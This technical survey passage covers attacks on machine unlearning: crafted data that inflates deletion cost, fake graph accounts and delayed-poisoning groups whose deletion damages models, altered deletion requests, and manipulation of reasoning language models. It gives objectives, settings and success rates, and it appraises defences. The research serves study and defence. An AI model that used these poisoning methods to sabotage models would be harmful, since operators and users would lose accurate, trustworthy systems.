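The operator can make the attack harder by increasing the noise, which raises the limit on β, or by increasing the regularisation, which shortens the corrections. Marchant and colleagues tested both on Binary-MNIST. The accuracy in the table is for models trained without crafted examples.

| Noise σ | Regularisation λ | Accuracy | Interval, ordinary | Interval, crafted |
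|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 96.2% | 3.58 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 96.8% | 5.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 95.8% | 16.4 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 188 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 93.2% | 9.32 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 95.4% | 132 | 8.15 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 1,640 | 512 |

The most accurate model is also the easiest to attack. Its interval falls from 5.80 to 0, so the first crafted deletion forces a retraining, though later ones don't always. When the attacker deleted 500 crafted examples from a model with the same settings, 38% of the deletions triggered retraining, compared with 16% for ordinary examples.

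With λ at 0.001, raising σ from 1 to 10 lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points and increases the retraining interval under attack from 0.22 to 8.15. Also raising λ to 0.01 lowers accuracy by another 2.8 points but increases the interval to 512. An attacker would then have to plant and delete more than 500 examples to cause a single retraining. Marchant and colleagues used 600 in that test, about 5% of the training set. Noise without enough regularisation is a bad choice, because with σ at 10 and λ at 0.00001, the model loses accuracy and even an ordinary deletion triggers retraining.

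These intervals are averages against one attack, and a better attack might do more damage. The worst-case bound guarantees a minimum, but it is very low. Even in the last row, it is only two deletions before retraining.

### Fixed running times, filters and delays

Some unlearning methods run for a fixed number of steps whatever the data, so crafted examples can't slow them down. But if that number is too small for a crafted example, part of its influence stays in the model. Marchant and colleagues warn that the same attack could then prevent proper erasure or leave the model in an unpredictable state. The operator could add more noise to mask the larger error, but this would reduce accuracy. Some simple models, including linear regression, naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour classifiers, don't have this problem because they have exact updates whose running time doesn't depend on the data.

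Another option is to reject highly influential examples before training, but some legitimate examples are also highly influential. A filter strict enough to stop the attack might also reject samples of unusual handwriting, and the model would get worse at reading it. An attacker could also keep each example's influence just below the filter's threshold and plant more examples.

An operator can also collect deletion requests and retrain on a schedule. Crafted examples then don't affect the amount of computation, but people have to wait for their data to be removed from the model. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", although CNIL accepts periodic retraining. Approximate updates can also process requests in batches, but Guo and colleagues' worst-case bound grows with the square of the batch size, whereas it grows only linearly with the number of requests when they are processed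 separately.

Attackers can sometimes increase the computation needed for deletion without planting any data. *ERASER* (2023) studies a prediction service with several models, where disagreement between the models can trigger unlearning. An attacker can send random noise as queries, because the models are likely to disagree about it. The proposed defences are to screen out or refuse such queries, which could also affect honest users with unusual inputs.

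### Certified methods for neural networks

Guo and colleagues' method can't certify a whole neural network, because its proof requires a convex loss. It can certify a linear classifier on top of a network trained on public data, as in the scene experiment. For networks trained on private data, the review by Zhang and colleagues describes fine-tuning on the retain set with added noise.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, developed a version that makes no assumptions about the loss. They first shorten the parameter vector to length $C_0$ if it is longer than that. They then take T training steps with step size η on the retained data, shortening each gradient to at most $C_1$ and adding noise after each step. Without regularisation, the guarantee holds if the noise variance is

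$$\frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,T}\,\big(C_0 + C_1\eta T\big)^2$$

The operator chooses every quantity in this formula. After the first shortening, a model trained on the forget set and one trained without it are at most $2C_0$ apart, whatever the deleted data. Each later step adds at most $2C_1\eta$ to this distance. The operator therefore knows in advance how much noise and how many steps to use, and crafted examples can't change either number.

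The formula does not include the computation needed to restore the model's accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 run, the noisy steps reduced accuracy to almost zero, and ordinary fine-tuning was needed to restore it. With a network of about 20,000 parameters, reaching 40% accuracy took 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining, and reaching 50% took 23 passes, compared with 30. For a larger network with pretrained features, reaching 60% on CIFAR-100 took 32 passes, compared with 34. When unlearning takes nearly as much computation as retraining, an attacker gains little from crafted examples and could force almost as much computation by deleting ordinary ones, unless the operator processes requests in batches.

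Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the data, so their tests don't show whether planted examples could make recovery slower. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, criticise this common choice because real requests depend on people's wishes, their social circles and the data itself. The guarantee also assumes that requests don't depend on earlier versions of the model, so it doesn't cover an attacker who watches the model before choosing the next deletion.

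### Long sequences of requests

Some older certified methods need more computation per request as requests accumulate, even without an attacker. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) compared several of these methods in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, using logistic regression on features from a frozen network. One method, Langevin Unlearning, needed 474 more steps for each request than for the one before, and after the third request its total computation exceeded that of retraining every time. Their own method needed five steps per request for the same accuracy.

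It achieves this by comparing the model with a run that left out only the latest group of deleted examples, rather than with a model retrained without any of the deleted data. The number of steps is fixed, and the noise has an upper limit that depends on the size of the group and the required privacy level but not on what the examples contain, so a crafted example is no harder to delete than any other.

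The guarantee is valid only if the deletion requests are independent. Benarroch and colleagues tested this with a user whose data consisted of 16 copies of one mislabelled image. They scored how well an observer could tell whether the user's data had been in the training set; the certified limit was 0.30. The score was 0.15 when the user deleted everything at once, but rose to 0.36, 0.56 and 0.91 when the user split the deletion into two, four and eight requests. Users who split a request mainly give up their own privacy, so this wouldn't help someone who only wants to waste the operator's computing time. It could matter more to an attacker who wants planted data to leave a trace, or to honest people who quit a service together.

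Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) return to Newton steps for convex models in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*. They prove that one to three steps per deletion are enough, depending on the type of certificate and on whether the operator may keep an unpublished version of the model. After each step, the method checks the actual gradient instead of adding up loose bounds, so an attacker would have to cause a real error to slow it down. If the model fails the check after the last permitted step, the method continues with ordinary gradient descent until the model passes.

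The limit on the number of steps holds with high probability when the features are normally distributed and the order of deletions is fixed in advance. Crafted examples need not satisfy either condition. Without them, the proof guarantees that the extra descent will finish, but not that it will finish quickly. Even with random data, 14 of 3,000 deletions in one experiment needed the extra descent. It starts from a partly corrected model, so it should usually take less work than retraining from scratch, but Shang and colleagues did not test it against an attacker.

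Guarantees that hold only for typical data can also put privacy at risk. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* allows its certification to fail for a small fraction of randomly drawn datasets. That is reasonable when nobody chooses the data, but an attacker can try to create one of the datasets where it fails. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, crafted data can slow the operator down but can't invalidate the certificate. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) accounts for malicious deletion requests but assumes that attackers can't craft features to manipulate the similarity score its error bound depends on.

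### Designing models for cheap deletion

*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) proposes storing only a selected part of the training data, which makes deletion faster and leaves less for an intruder to find. Its guarantee covers attackers who can see only what the system has stored. To slow deletion, an attacker would probably have to plant examples that the selection procedure keeps.

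*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) proposes a model that unlearns by deleting a key. On CIFAR-10, deletion took almost no time, while ten other unlearning methods for neural networks took between 106 and 1,941 seconds, the slowest taking about as long as 11 passes of ordinary training. Training the new model took about 2% longer per pass. With this design, an attacker trying to slow down unlearning has almost no computation to increase at deletion time.

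## Planted examples that damage a model when deleted

Some planted examples do little harm in the training set but ruin a model's predictions when the operator deletes them. Liu and colleagues describe attacks with planted data as ones in which deletion exposes poison that stays behind. In the attack that Zhang, Wang and Wang published in March 2026, the attacker instead asks the operator to delete every planted example, and the damage is supposed to come from the unlearning update itself.

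### Fake accounts in a graph

Each layer of a graph neural network combines an account's features with those of the accounts it links to, so in a two-layer model one account can affect how the model classifies others up to two links away.

The attacker creates fake accounts, chooses their profiles, labels and links, and requests their deletion after training. Zhang, Wang and Wang set three aims. Deleting the accounts should ruin predictions for other members. Until then, the model should be as accurate as usual. It should also stay accurate when other people delete their accounts, since otherwise an honest request could set off the damage early. The attacker therefore solves

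$$\max_{P}\; \sum_{v} \ell_v(\theta_{-P}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{v} \ell_v(\theta_{-B})$$

P is the set of fake accounts and B is a sample of genuine ones. The parameters are $\theta_{-P}$ after the operator unlearns P and $\theta_{-B}$ after the operator unlearns B. Both sums total the loss over members whose labels are not public, and λ sets the weight of honest deletions. No term measures accuracy before any deletion. To preserve that accuracy, the attacker relies on a limit on the number of links. The second sum probably helps too, because unlearning a few genuine accounts should barely change the parameters.

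The attacker doesn't know the true labels in these sums, so they train their own network on the graph and treat its predictions, called pseudo-labels, as correct. They model the unlearning as the single ascent step described earlier, with a step size of 0.1 and equal weight on forgetting and retaining.

### Accuracy before and after deletion

Zhang, Wang and Wang tested the attack on four standard datasets. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are collections of scientific papers linked by citations, and Flickr is a graph of photographs. They trained a two-layer network on 90% of the members and tested it on the other 10%. The fake accounts equalled 5% of the graph and had five links each. The three unlearning methods were GIF, which uses influence functions; CEU, which is meant to give certified removal; and gradient ascent.

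The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in percent. The random accounts have random features, labels and links.

| Method and dataset | No fake accounts | Optimised accounts, before deletion | Optimised accounts, after deletion | Random accounts, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF, Cora | 85.0 | 81.6 | 61.0 | 84.4 |
| GIF, Citeseer | 73.6 | 73.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 |
| GIF, Pubmed | 83.1 | 83.5 | 24.4 | 77.8 |
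| GIF, Flickr | 43.6 | 43.2 | 28.6 | 43.5 |
| CEU, Cora | 82.1 | 79.0 | 58.0 | 82.4 |
| CEU, Citeseer | 72.4 | 72.7 | 22.8 | 73.2 |
| CEU, Pubmed | 80.8 | 81.0 | 21.5 | 38.5 |
| CEU, Flickr | 44.4 | 43.2 | 28.6 | 43.2 |
| Ascent, Cora | 84.4 | 82.6 | 47.9 | 51.7 |
| Ascent, Citeseer | 74.2 | 73.5 | 41.4 | 46.1 |
| Ascent, Pubmed | 83.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 | 70.4 |
| Ascent, Flickr | 44.6 | 43.2 | 30.1 | 43.2 |

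Deleting the optimised accounts lowered accuracy by 13 to 60 points, whereas unlearning without any fake accounts lowered it by at most about 6 points. On Pubmed, GIF and CEU left the model less accurate than random guessing among the three classes.

Optimisation made the biggest difference against GIF, where random accounts did little harm. Gradient ascent is so fragile that random accounts did nearly as much damage on Cora as optimised ones. Three existing attacks that add nodes to a graph without considering unlearning mostly did much less damage than the new one. The closest, UGBA, lowered accuracy on Citeseer by 29 points under gradient ascent, compared with 32 for the new attack.

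The Flickr results are the least informative. One of the simpler attacks left accuracy on Flickr at 43.16% in all five runs, probably because the model put every photograph in the largest class. If so, the undamaged model was hardly better than a constant guess. The Pubmed figure for GIF is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

The attack mostly met its second aim, although on Cora the fake accounts lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points before any deletion. An operator probably wouldn't notice this drop, because they would have no attack-free model for comparison. The third aim depends on the second sum in the objective. Without that sum, unlearning one random genuine account lowered the Citeseer score from 73.8% to 65.2%. When it was included, the score fell only to 72.9%, and deleting the fake accounts was still just as damaging. But this test deleted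 only one genuine account, so it is unclear whether the model would stay accurate after hundreds of genuine deletion requests.

On both Pubmed and Citeseer, deleting the fake accounts did more damage under GIF and CEU than under ascent, the method the attacker had prepared them for. The attack also worked on other model designs, including a graph attention network, whose accuracy on Cora fell to near random. Using more fake accounts or more links per account than the default settings added little damage.

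### Would retraining have prevented the damage?

If the operator deletes all the fake accounts and retrains, the training data are the same as they would have been without the attack. The first column of the table is therefore an estimate of the retrained model's accuracy. For Pubmed under GIF, that estimate is 83.1%, compared with 24.4% after the approximate update. If the estimate is right, the approximation causes all of the damage.

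As printed, the attacker's objective evaluates the unlearned model on the graph with the fake accounts still in it, although a real deletion would remove them. If the reported accuracies were measured the same way, the accounts' links could be causing some of the damage. A model retrained without the fake accounts might then lose accuracy too, because its training would not have included those links. Results for a retrained model would have settled the question, but Zhang, Wang and Wang do not report them.

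The CEU results raise the same doubt. A certificate with small ε and δ would make a 60-point gap between the unlearned and retrained models practically impossible. So either the links did much of the damage, or the certificate was too weak or didn't apply to this network. It's quite plausible that it didn't apply, since a two-layer network's loss isn't convex.

*A Cognac Shot to Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that approximate graph unlearning is unreliable. It found that existing methods failed to remove the effect of manipulated data even when the operator knew exactly which data to remove. This attack instead seems to exploit unlearning that overshoots.

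Zhang, Wang and Wang did not test any defences. They stress that the law requires operators to honour deletion requests, but it doesn't require them to use an approximate update. An operator who tests each updated model before using it would notice a fall from 84% to 24%, and could discard the update and retrain. The attack would then only waste computing time, like the attacks in the previous section. A proved error bound may not help if, like the one in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, it assumes that the training process was secure.

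### Choosing the target after training

The graph attacker must decide what to damage before submitting any data. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the Dynamic Delayed Poisoning Attack (DDPA), which postpones this choice. The attacker plants several groups of examples and later decides which to delete.

The numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10 from earlier have a mean of 5. If the attacker adds 25 and −15, the mean stays at 5. After training, they can delete −15 to raise the mean to 9, or delete 25 to lower it to 1.

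A model with more parameters can move in more directions, so the attacker needs more groups. Let $v_i$ be the pull of group i on the parameters and $a_i$ the share of that group that the attacker deletes. For small changes,

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad \sum_i v_i = 0$$

The pulls cancel as long as all the groups are present. In a plane, an attacker can move the model in any direction by deleting examples from three groups that pull at 120 degrees to each other. For example, deleting all of one group and half of another moves the model at right angles to the second group's pull. In k dimensions, the attacker needs k + 1 groups at equal distances from each other, which form a regular simplex. Zhou and colleagues search for group centres that make the simplex as regular, large and well centred as possible, then draw examples from a normal distribution around each centre.

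The paper uses five groups by default, which give only about four independent directions in a network with millions of parameters. The attacker therefore can't move the model wherever they like, although the paper describes the attack that way. The attack works only if a harmful set of parameters happens to lie within reach. The paper also gives a formula for the share of parameter space that the simplex covers, but the formula divides the volume of a low-dimensional shape by that of a high-dimensional ball, so the result is not a meaningful proportion. As printed, the formula gives a smaller share for a simplex with longer edges.

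### Finding examples with a predictable effect

Deleting a group of examples is useful to the attacker only if they can predict the model's parameters afterwards. A network's loss can have several local minima, and the update may lead to one the attacker did not intend. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for examples whose loss is nearly convex in the region that the simplex covers.

To measure this, they compare the loss with its convex envelope, the highest convex function that never rises above it. Take the one-parameter loss (w² − 1)², which has dips at −1 and 1. Its envelope is flat between the two dips, so the largest gap between loss and envelope is 1, at w = 0. Between w = 1 and w = 2, the loss is already convex and there is no gap. The attacker picks group centres x that keep the total of the largest gaps small:

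$$\sum_{x}\; \max_{w \in S}\, \big|L_x(w) - L'_x(w)\big|$$

Here S is the region the simplex covers, $L_x$ is the loss on example x and $L'_x$ is its envelope. The attacker uses the envelope only to choose examples, so the operator's loss doesn't change.

Finding an exact envelope can take far too much computation. The method instead uses the highest flat surface that stays below the loss at the corners and along the edges of the region, which Zhou and colleagues call a convex polyhedral approximation. The theorem behind it is wrong as printed. It covers functions of two variables that are already convex, and for these, checking only the corners and edges can give a surface that lies above the function in the middle. For x² + y² on a square with corners at (±1, ±1), the theorem gives an envelope of 1 at the centre, where the function is 0. The experiments are therefore much better evidence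 for DDPA than the theory is.

### What DDPA achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested DDPA on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (another collection of small photographs) and SST-2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative. They used five unlearning methods, including SISA, which *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) classes as exact. SISA uses the sharded retraining described earlier. It also adds the data in each shard in slices and saves the model after every slice, so a deletion only requires retraining from the last save before the deleted example was added.

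The table compares SISA with a first-order update, which uses only gradients, when the operator deletes 5% of the training data. The success rate is the share of targeted inputs that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. It was zero before deletion in every case.

| Dataset | Test accuracy, first-order | Success rate, first-order | Test accuracy, SISA | Success rate, SISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
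| CIFAR-100 | 48.3% → 44.1% | 92.0% | 47.8% → 43.2% | 89.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 41.8% → 33.5% | 86.0% | 42.4% → 33.1% | 89.2% |
| SST-2 | 91.9% → 86.3% | 80.9% | 92.0% → 85.0% | 81.2% |

DDPA mainly causes mistakes on inputs the attacker has chosen, whereas the graph attack ruins the whole model. Larger deletions do more damage to overall accuracy, which fell from 45.6% to 28.7% on Tiny ImageNet when the operator deleted 20% of the data with SISA. The experiments don't compare this with deleting the same number of ordinary examples, so some of these losses may come from having less data.

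DDPA's advantage over other attacks is smaller than the paper suggests. Zhou and colleagues report an average increase in success rate of 22.74% on CIFAR-100, but in their table for 5% deletion, DDPA beats the average of nine earlier attacks by only about 7 percentage points. Its main strength is flexibility. The other attackers had to divide their planted data among up to 20 possible target classes, and their success rates fell significantly as the number of targets grew. The weakest of these attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 88.3% for DDPA's best result.

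It is less clear how much the geometry contributes. On CIFAR-100 with the first-order update, the attack still had a success rate of 80.0% without the simplex and 81.3% without the convexity condition, so each adds about ten points.

The image classifier was also easy to attack. It got about 98% of its CIFAR-100 training images right but only 48% of the test images, and Zhou and colleagues trained it without data augmentation (random changes such as crops and flips). Dagréou and colleagues' canaries had a much larger effect on models trained without augmentation, so DDPA may work less well against a more carefully trained model.

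### Why exact unlearning does not stop DDPA

SISA and the first-order update give similar results, so approximation error can't be the main cause of DDPA's success. A better explanation is that the attacker deletes only some of the planted groups. In the example with the mean, retraining after deleting −15 gives exactly 9, because 25 is still in the retain set. Camouflage attacks still work after retraining for the same reason.

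This explanation assumes that some planted data remain after the deletion. The threat model describes the deleted examples as a subset of the planted ones, but the experiments use the same percentages, 5% to 20%, for both. If the operator had deleted everything the attacker planted, exact retraining would have produced a model trained on none of it, and a success rate near 90% would be very hard to explain.

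*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that SISA's guarantee of matching retraining from scratch can also fail when the attacker sees the model before choosing what to delete. In the counterexample, every input appears twice in the training data, and the published predictions can reveal how the copies are split between the shards. The attacker can then choose deletions that leave an arrangement a fresh random split would be unlikely to produce. A DDPA attacker sees the model's parameters before choosing, but this probably can't explain the success rates, because each retrained shard still contains nothing learned from the deleted examples.

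An operator who can trace all the planted groups to one contributor should be able to stop DDPA by removing everything that person supplied, even if the deletion request covers only part of it, and then retraining. Tracing would be much harder if the attacker spread the groups over many accounts.

### What the attacker needs

Both attacks require preparation before the operator trains the model. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of existing attacks on unlearning, which need either such preparation or a comparison of the model before and after deletion.

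The two attackers also need different kinds of access. Zhang, Wang and Wang call their setting black-box because the attacker can't see the victim's model, but the attacker can see the graph, including other members' features and links. On a real social network, much of this information would be private, and many platforms let people refuse a link. DDPA's attacker sees none of the other training data but knows the model's design, its training procedure and, at the time of the deletion request, its parameters. This access is plausible for a model with published weights, but much less plausible for one that people can only query.

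The share of planted data is high in both cases. On CIFAR-100, 5% is about 2,500 images, and in a training set of a billion examples it would be 50 million. Zhang, Wang and Wang also tried fake accounts equal to 1% of the graph, but Zhou and colleagues did not go below 5%. The graph experiments also favour the attacker because each fake account has five links and only a tenth of the members are tested, which at 5% gives two and a half planted links for every tested member. Reaching the same proportion on a large platform would take a huge number of fake accounts.

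The datasets are small by current standards. Cora has about 2,700 papers, so the attacker adds about 135 fake ones. On Flickr, the largest of the four graphs, Zhang, Wang and Wang had to simplify the optimisation, and they leave graphs with billions of members to future work. The largest model in the DDPA experiments is a three-billion-parameter language model, which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on 20,000 short sentences. They did not test data planted in its original training.

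Neither study establishes how hard the planted data would be to find. Zhou and colleagues ran three tools for detecting backdoors, and none flagged DDPA. But the attack doesn't use a trigger, so these tools may be unsuited to detecting it. Examples drawn around five centres might form visible clusters, so searching for unusually similar training examples would be a more direct test.

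## Deletion requests for altered or selected data

The graph attack and DDPA begin before training, when the attacker plants data. An attacker can skip that step if the operator unlearns whatever data a deletion request contains. An unlearning method takes a trained model and a forget set, and its designers normally assume the forget set comes from the training data. Huang and colleagues studied what happens when nobody checks that it does.

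A deletion update can be exact for every honest request and still let an attacker control the result. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10 add up to 20, so an operator can delete a number x from their mean by computing (20 − x)/3. Deleting a genuine 4 gives 5.33, the mean of the remaining numbers. But if the owner of that 4 submits 40 instead, the formula gives −6.67, which is lower than any number in the data.

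### Altered copies

In Huang and colleagues' main setting, the attacker has contributed some training images and knows which unlearning method the operator uses. The attacker keeps the labels and changes the pixels to solve

$$\max_{X}\; L_R\big(U(\hat\theta, X, R)\big)$$

Here X is the set of submitted images, U is the unlearning method, and $L_R$ is the loss on the retain set R after unlearning. Unlike the graph attacker, this attacker doesn't have to keep the model accurate before the deletion, because the model is already trained. An attacker with full access to the model computes the gradient by differentiating through the unlearning steps, while a black-box attacker estimates it from trial deletions.

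Huang and colleagues prove that such an attack exists for a simple linear classifier. The classifier's weight vector is a sum over its n training examples, with labels y of +1 or −1:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The classifier labels an input $x$ by the sign of $w^\top x$. The inputs are random vectors of length close to 1 in a space with so many dimensions that they are nearly orthogonal. For each training example, $y_i w^\top x_i$ is therefore close to 1, so the classifier gets every training example right. To unlearn an example, the operator subtracts its term $y_i x_i$ from $w$, which gives exactly the weights $w_R$ that training on the retain set would give.

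The attacker moves each input in the request a small distance ε along w, towards the side of its own label:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, y\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Subtracting yx′ removes the genuine term and also a small piece of w, because y² = 1. After m such deletions, the weights are

$$w_R - \frac{m\varepsilon}{\|w\|}\,w$$

On a retained example, both $y\,w_R^\top x$ and $y\,w^\top x$ are close to 1, so the new output times the label is about 1 − mε/‖w‖. When m exceeds ‖w‖/ε, this is negative and the classifier gets every retained example wrong. Since ‖w‖ is about √n, an attacker who moves each input by a tenth of its length needs a little over 1,000 altered copies to ruin a classifier trained on 10,000 examples. The alterations add up because they all push in the same direction, unlike the original inputs, which point in many directions.

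The theorem's conditions are far from ordinary practice. For 10,000 examples, the inputs would need more than two billion dimensions. With so few examples for so many dimensions, the classifier can't predict new data well, so the proof covers only the loss of accuracy on retained examples. The theorem also doesn't explain the results for neural networks, where ten images can be enough to cause damage. The unlearning methods in those experiments average the gradient over the request, so adding more images doesn't make the update larger. Huang and colleagues suspect that small changes to the pixels cause much larger changes in a network's gradients.

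### Results by request size

The CIFAR-10 experiments used the model from a public 2023 unlearning competition, and the ImageNet experiments used a standard pretrained network. The table shows the average drop in retain set accuracy, in percentage points, under gradient ascent unlearning, compared with deleting the same number of unaltered images. Each figure covers five random starting sets and uses the attack settings that did the most damage.

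| Images in the request | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 27.0 | 79.6 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 15.6 | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 96.7 | 26.4 |

Honest requests do little harm by comparison. Accuracy on the retain set averaged 97.9% after the operator unlearned ten unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and 99.4% after the operator unlearned a hundred.

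For requests of ten ImageNet images, the black-box attack did more damage than the white-box attack. A white-box attacker could also use the black-box method, so the white-box figure of 32 points probably understates the possible damage because of a poor search. The black-box results on ImageNet also varied widely. For requests of 50 images, the mean was 56 points with a standard deviation of 46, so the attack severely damaged some models and barely affected others.

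The black-box results for CIFAR-10 are inconsistent. The preprint's text gives a maximum drop of 89.6 points on the retain set, but the largest drop in its table is 42.1. Huang and colleagues still report in their 2025 ICLR abstract that the attack reduced test accuracy to 8.5%. In the preprint's tables, test accuracy fell by at most 38 points from about 87%, which would leave roughly 49%. The tables break the results down by request size and are the more cautious source.

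The attacker can also concentrate the damage on one class. An attacker with white-box access and a hundred images reduced accuracy on the chosen CIFAR-10 class by 55 to 92 points, depending on the class, while accuracy on the other classes fell by less than 10. An operator who looks only at overall accuracy would see a much smaller drop.

The submitted images don't have to resemble the training data. In the black-box setting, a request that started from ten images of random pixels lowered accuracy on retained CIFAR-10 images by 67 points, more than any request that started from real photographs. But almost any check on the submitted images would catch random pixels.

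### Checking the submitted images

An operator can store a short code for each training image instead of the image itself, then compare it with the code of the submitted image. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it would reject every altered copy, including one from an honest user whose photo app has compressed the file again. Huang and colleagues therefore tested checks that tolerate small differences: four image hashes, an embedding called LPIPS that approximates how similar two images look to people, and pixel distance, which requires the original images.

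They compared a hundred altered CIFAR-10 images with honest copies compressed as JPEG files at quality 80, a common setting. The score in the table is the probability that the check rates an altered image as more suspicious than an honest copy. A perfect check would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Check | Attacker changes pixels freely | Attacker limits the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average hash | 0.96 | 0.40 |
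| Perceptual hash | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Difference hash | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Wavelet hash | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| LPIPS | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pixel distance | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All six checks worked well when the size of the changes was unlimited. When the attacker limited the size, the attack still lowered accuracy on the retain set by 84 points, compared with 93 without the limit, and every check did worse than guessing. A score of 0.00 means that every altered image was closer to its original than every honest copy was, so any threshold loose enough to accept the honest copies would also accept the altered images.

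The operator can avoid this trade-off by using the submitted image only to look up stored ones. In the protocol that Huang and colleagues propose, the operator finds the closest training images and unlearns those, so the attacker's pixels never reach the unlearning method. This requires the operator to keep the training data. The operator also has to check who contributed the matching images, because otherwise someone could submit a picture that resembles another person's photograph and have that photograph deleted.

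### Choosing which genuine examples to delete

Even when every deleted image is genuine, the choice of images matters. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random requests of each size from the CIFAR-10 training set, unlearned each one by gradient ascent, and measured the error on the retain set.

| Images in the request | Lowest error | Average error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% |
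| 20 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The 30.9% figure is the worst of 3,000 random draws, so an honest user could cause similar damage by bad luck. An attacker could search more systematically but usually has fewer images to choose from. Someone who contributed only 20 images could still make 184,756 different requests to delete ten of them. To find the worst request, they would need access to the model or a good substitute for it.

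The small errors in the table for requests of a hundred images might greatly understate the harm an attacker could do by picking a hundred unusual ones. An average over a hundred random images varies much less than an average over ten, so random draws almost never produce an extreme request of that size. Combining requests from many honest users before each update should still help, because their images would dilute a small malicious selection.

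Huang and colleagues repeated the test with exact unlearning, using 500 draws for each request size, and found that the model became slightly more vulnerable as requests grew, the opposite of the pattern for gradient ascent. Retraining avoids the error of the ascent step, but removing more training data still does more damage to the model.

*Challenging Forgets* (2024) uses bilevel optimisation to find the genuine examples whose influence is hardest to erase, as a worst-case test of unlearning methods. *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* proposes an attack in which the attacker poisons nothing and only requests the deletion of a small subset of the data they contributed. After the deletion, a trigger in the input changes the model's prediction. Checking the records and their ownership would not block this request, because the attacker did contribute the data.

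### Useful data that the attacker later withdraws

*Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed to pass a hash check. The attacker contributes data that help the model, then asks the operator to delete exactly those data. The attacker makes the data with dataset condensation, which compresses what a model would learn from many examples into a few synthetic ones. Because these examples improve training, automatic poison detectors label them benign.

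The attacker doesn't need to know the model or the unlearning method. Ma and colleagues consider attackers who know all of the training data (through a dishonest developer), part of it (through other contributors), or only their own data, and report that the attack works even in the last case. In their experiments, deleting at most 1% of the training data lowered accuracy by up to 50%. The condensed examples were also harder to unlearn than ordinary data, so deleting them would take more computation.

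Ma and colleagues explain the damage by saying that unlearning deletes the knowledge in the condensed examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because the examples summarise patterns also present in the other 99% of the data, and a model retrained on that data should learn most of them again. An approximate update, however, may suppress features that the condensed examples share with the retained ones. Ma and colleagues themselves list the attack as one on approximate unlearning only.

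Like the graph attack, this attack requires preparation before training, but filters that look for harmful training data should not be expected to find it. An earlier attack with altered copies needed a much larger deletion request. According to Ma and colleagues, that attack needed about 2,000 altered CIFAR-10 images, half of the examples in one class, to damage that class severely.

### Weaker robustness and federated learning

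Developers can train a model to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause a mistake. In *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2024), Zhao, Qian and colleagues present an attack called AdvUA that uses deletion requests to weaken this robustness. They report that a small fraction of malicious requests significantly reduces it, particularly in models trained to be robust. An operator would have to repeat the robustness tests after unlearning to notice the change, because accuracy on ordinary inputs can stay high while robustness falls.

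Deletion requests are harder to verify in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without sending their data to the central server, because the server has no stored records to compare with a request. FedMUA, an attack published in 2025, exploits this by asking the server to forget altered features of examples that strongly influence a target belonging to another client. It made the shared model misclassify its targets with a success rate of up to 80%, using only 0.3% malicious requests.

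### Reasoning models

In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attack language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They count an attack as successful only if the answer is wrong and the reasoning supports it, because a reader could easily notice a mismatch between the two.

They compare selected genuine examples with altered ones. For selection, they use a simplified form of gradient matching. Let g* be the gradient of the attacker's objective, which rewards a chosen wrong answer with matching reasoning, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the unlearning loss on training example i. The attacker gives each example a weight $\omega_i$, 1 if the request includes it and 0 if not, and maximises

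$$\sum_i \omega_i\,\langle g^*, g_i\rangle$$

Each example adds its own score to the sum, so the attacker can fill a request of fixed size with the highest-scoring examples. The method is fast, but it ignores how the model changes during unlearning. For the altered version, the attacker adds the same 20-token sequence to every example in the request and optimises that sequence.

Chen and colleagues call the first version an exact unlearning attack, but "exact" refers to the unaltered training data. The updates used approximate methods, namely gradient ascent, two variants of it, and RMU, which changes the model's internal representations.

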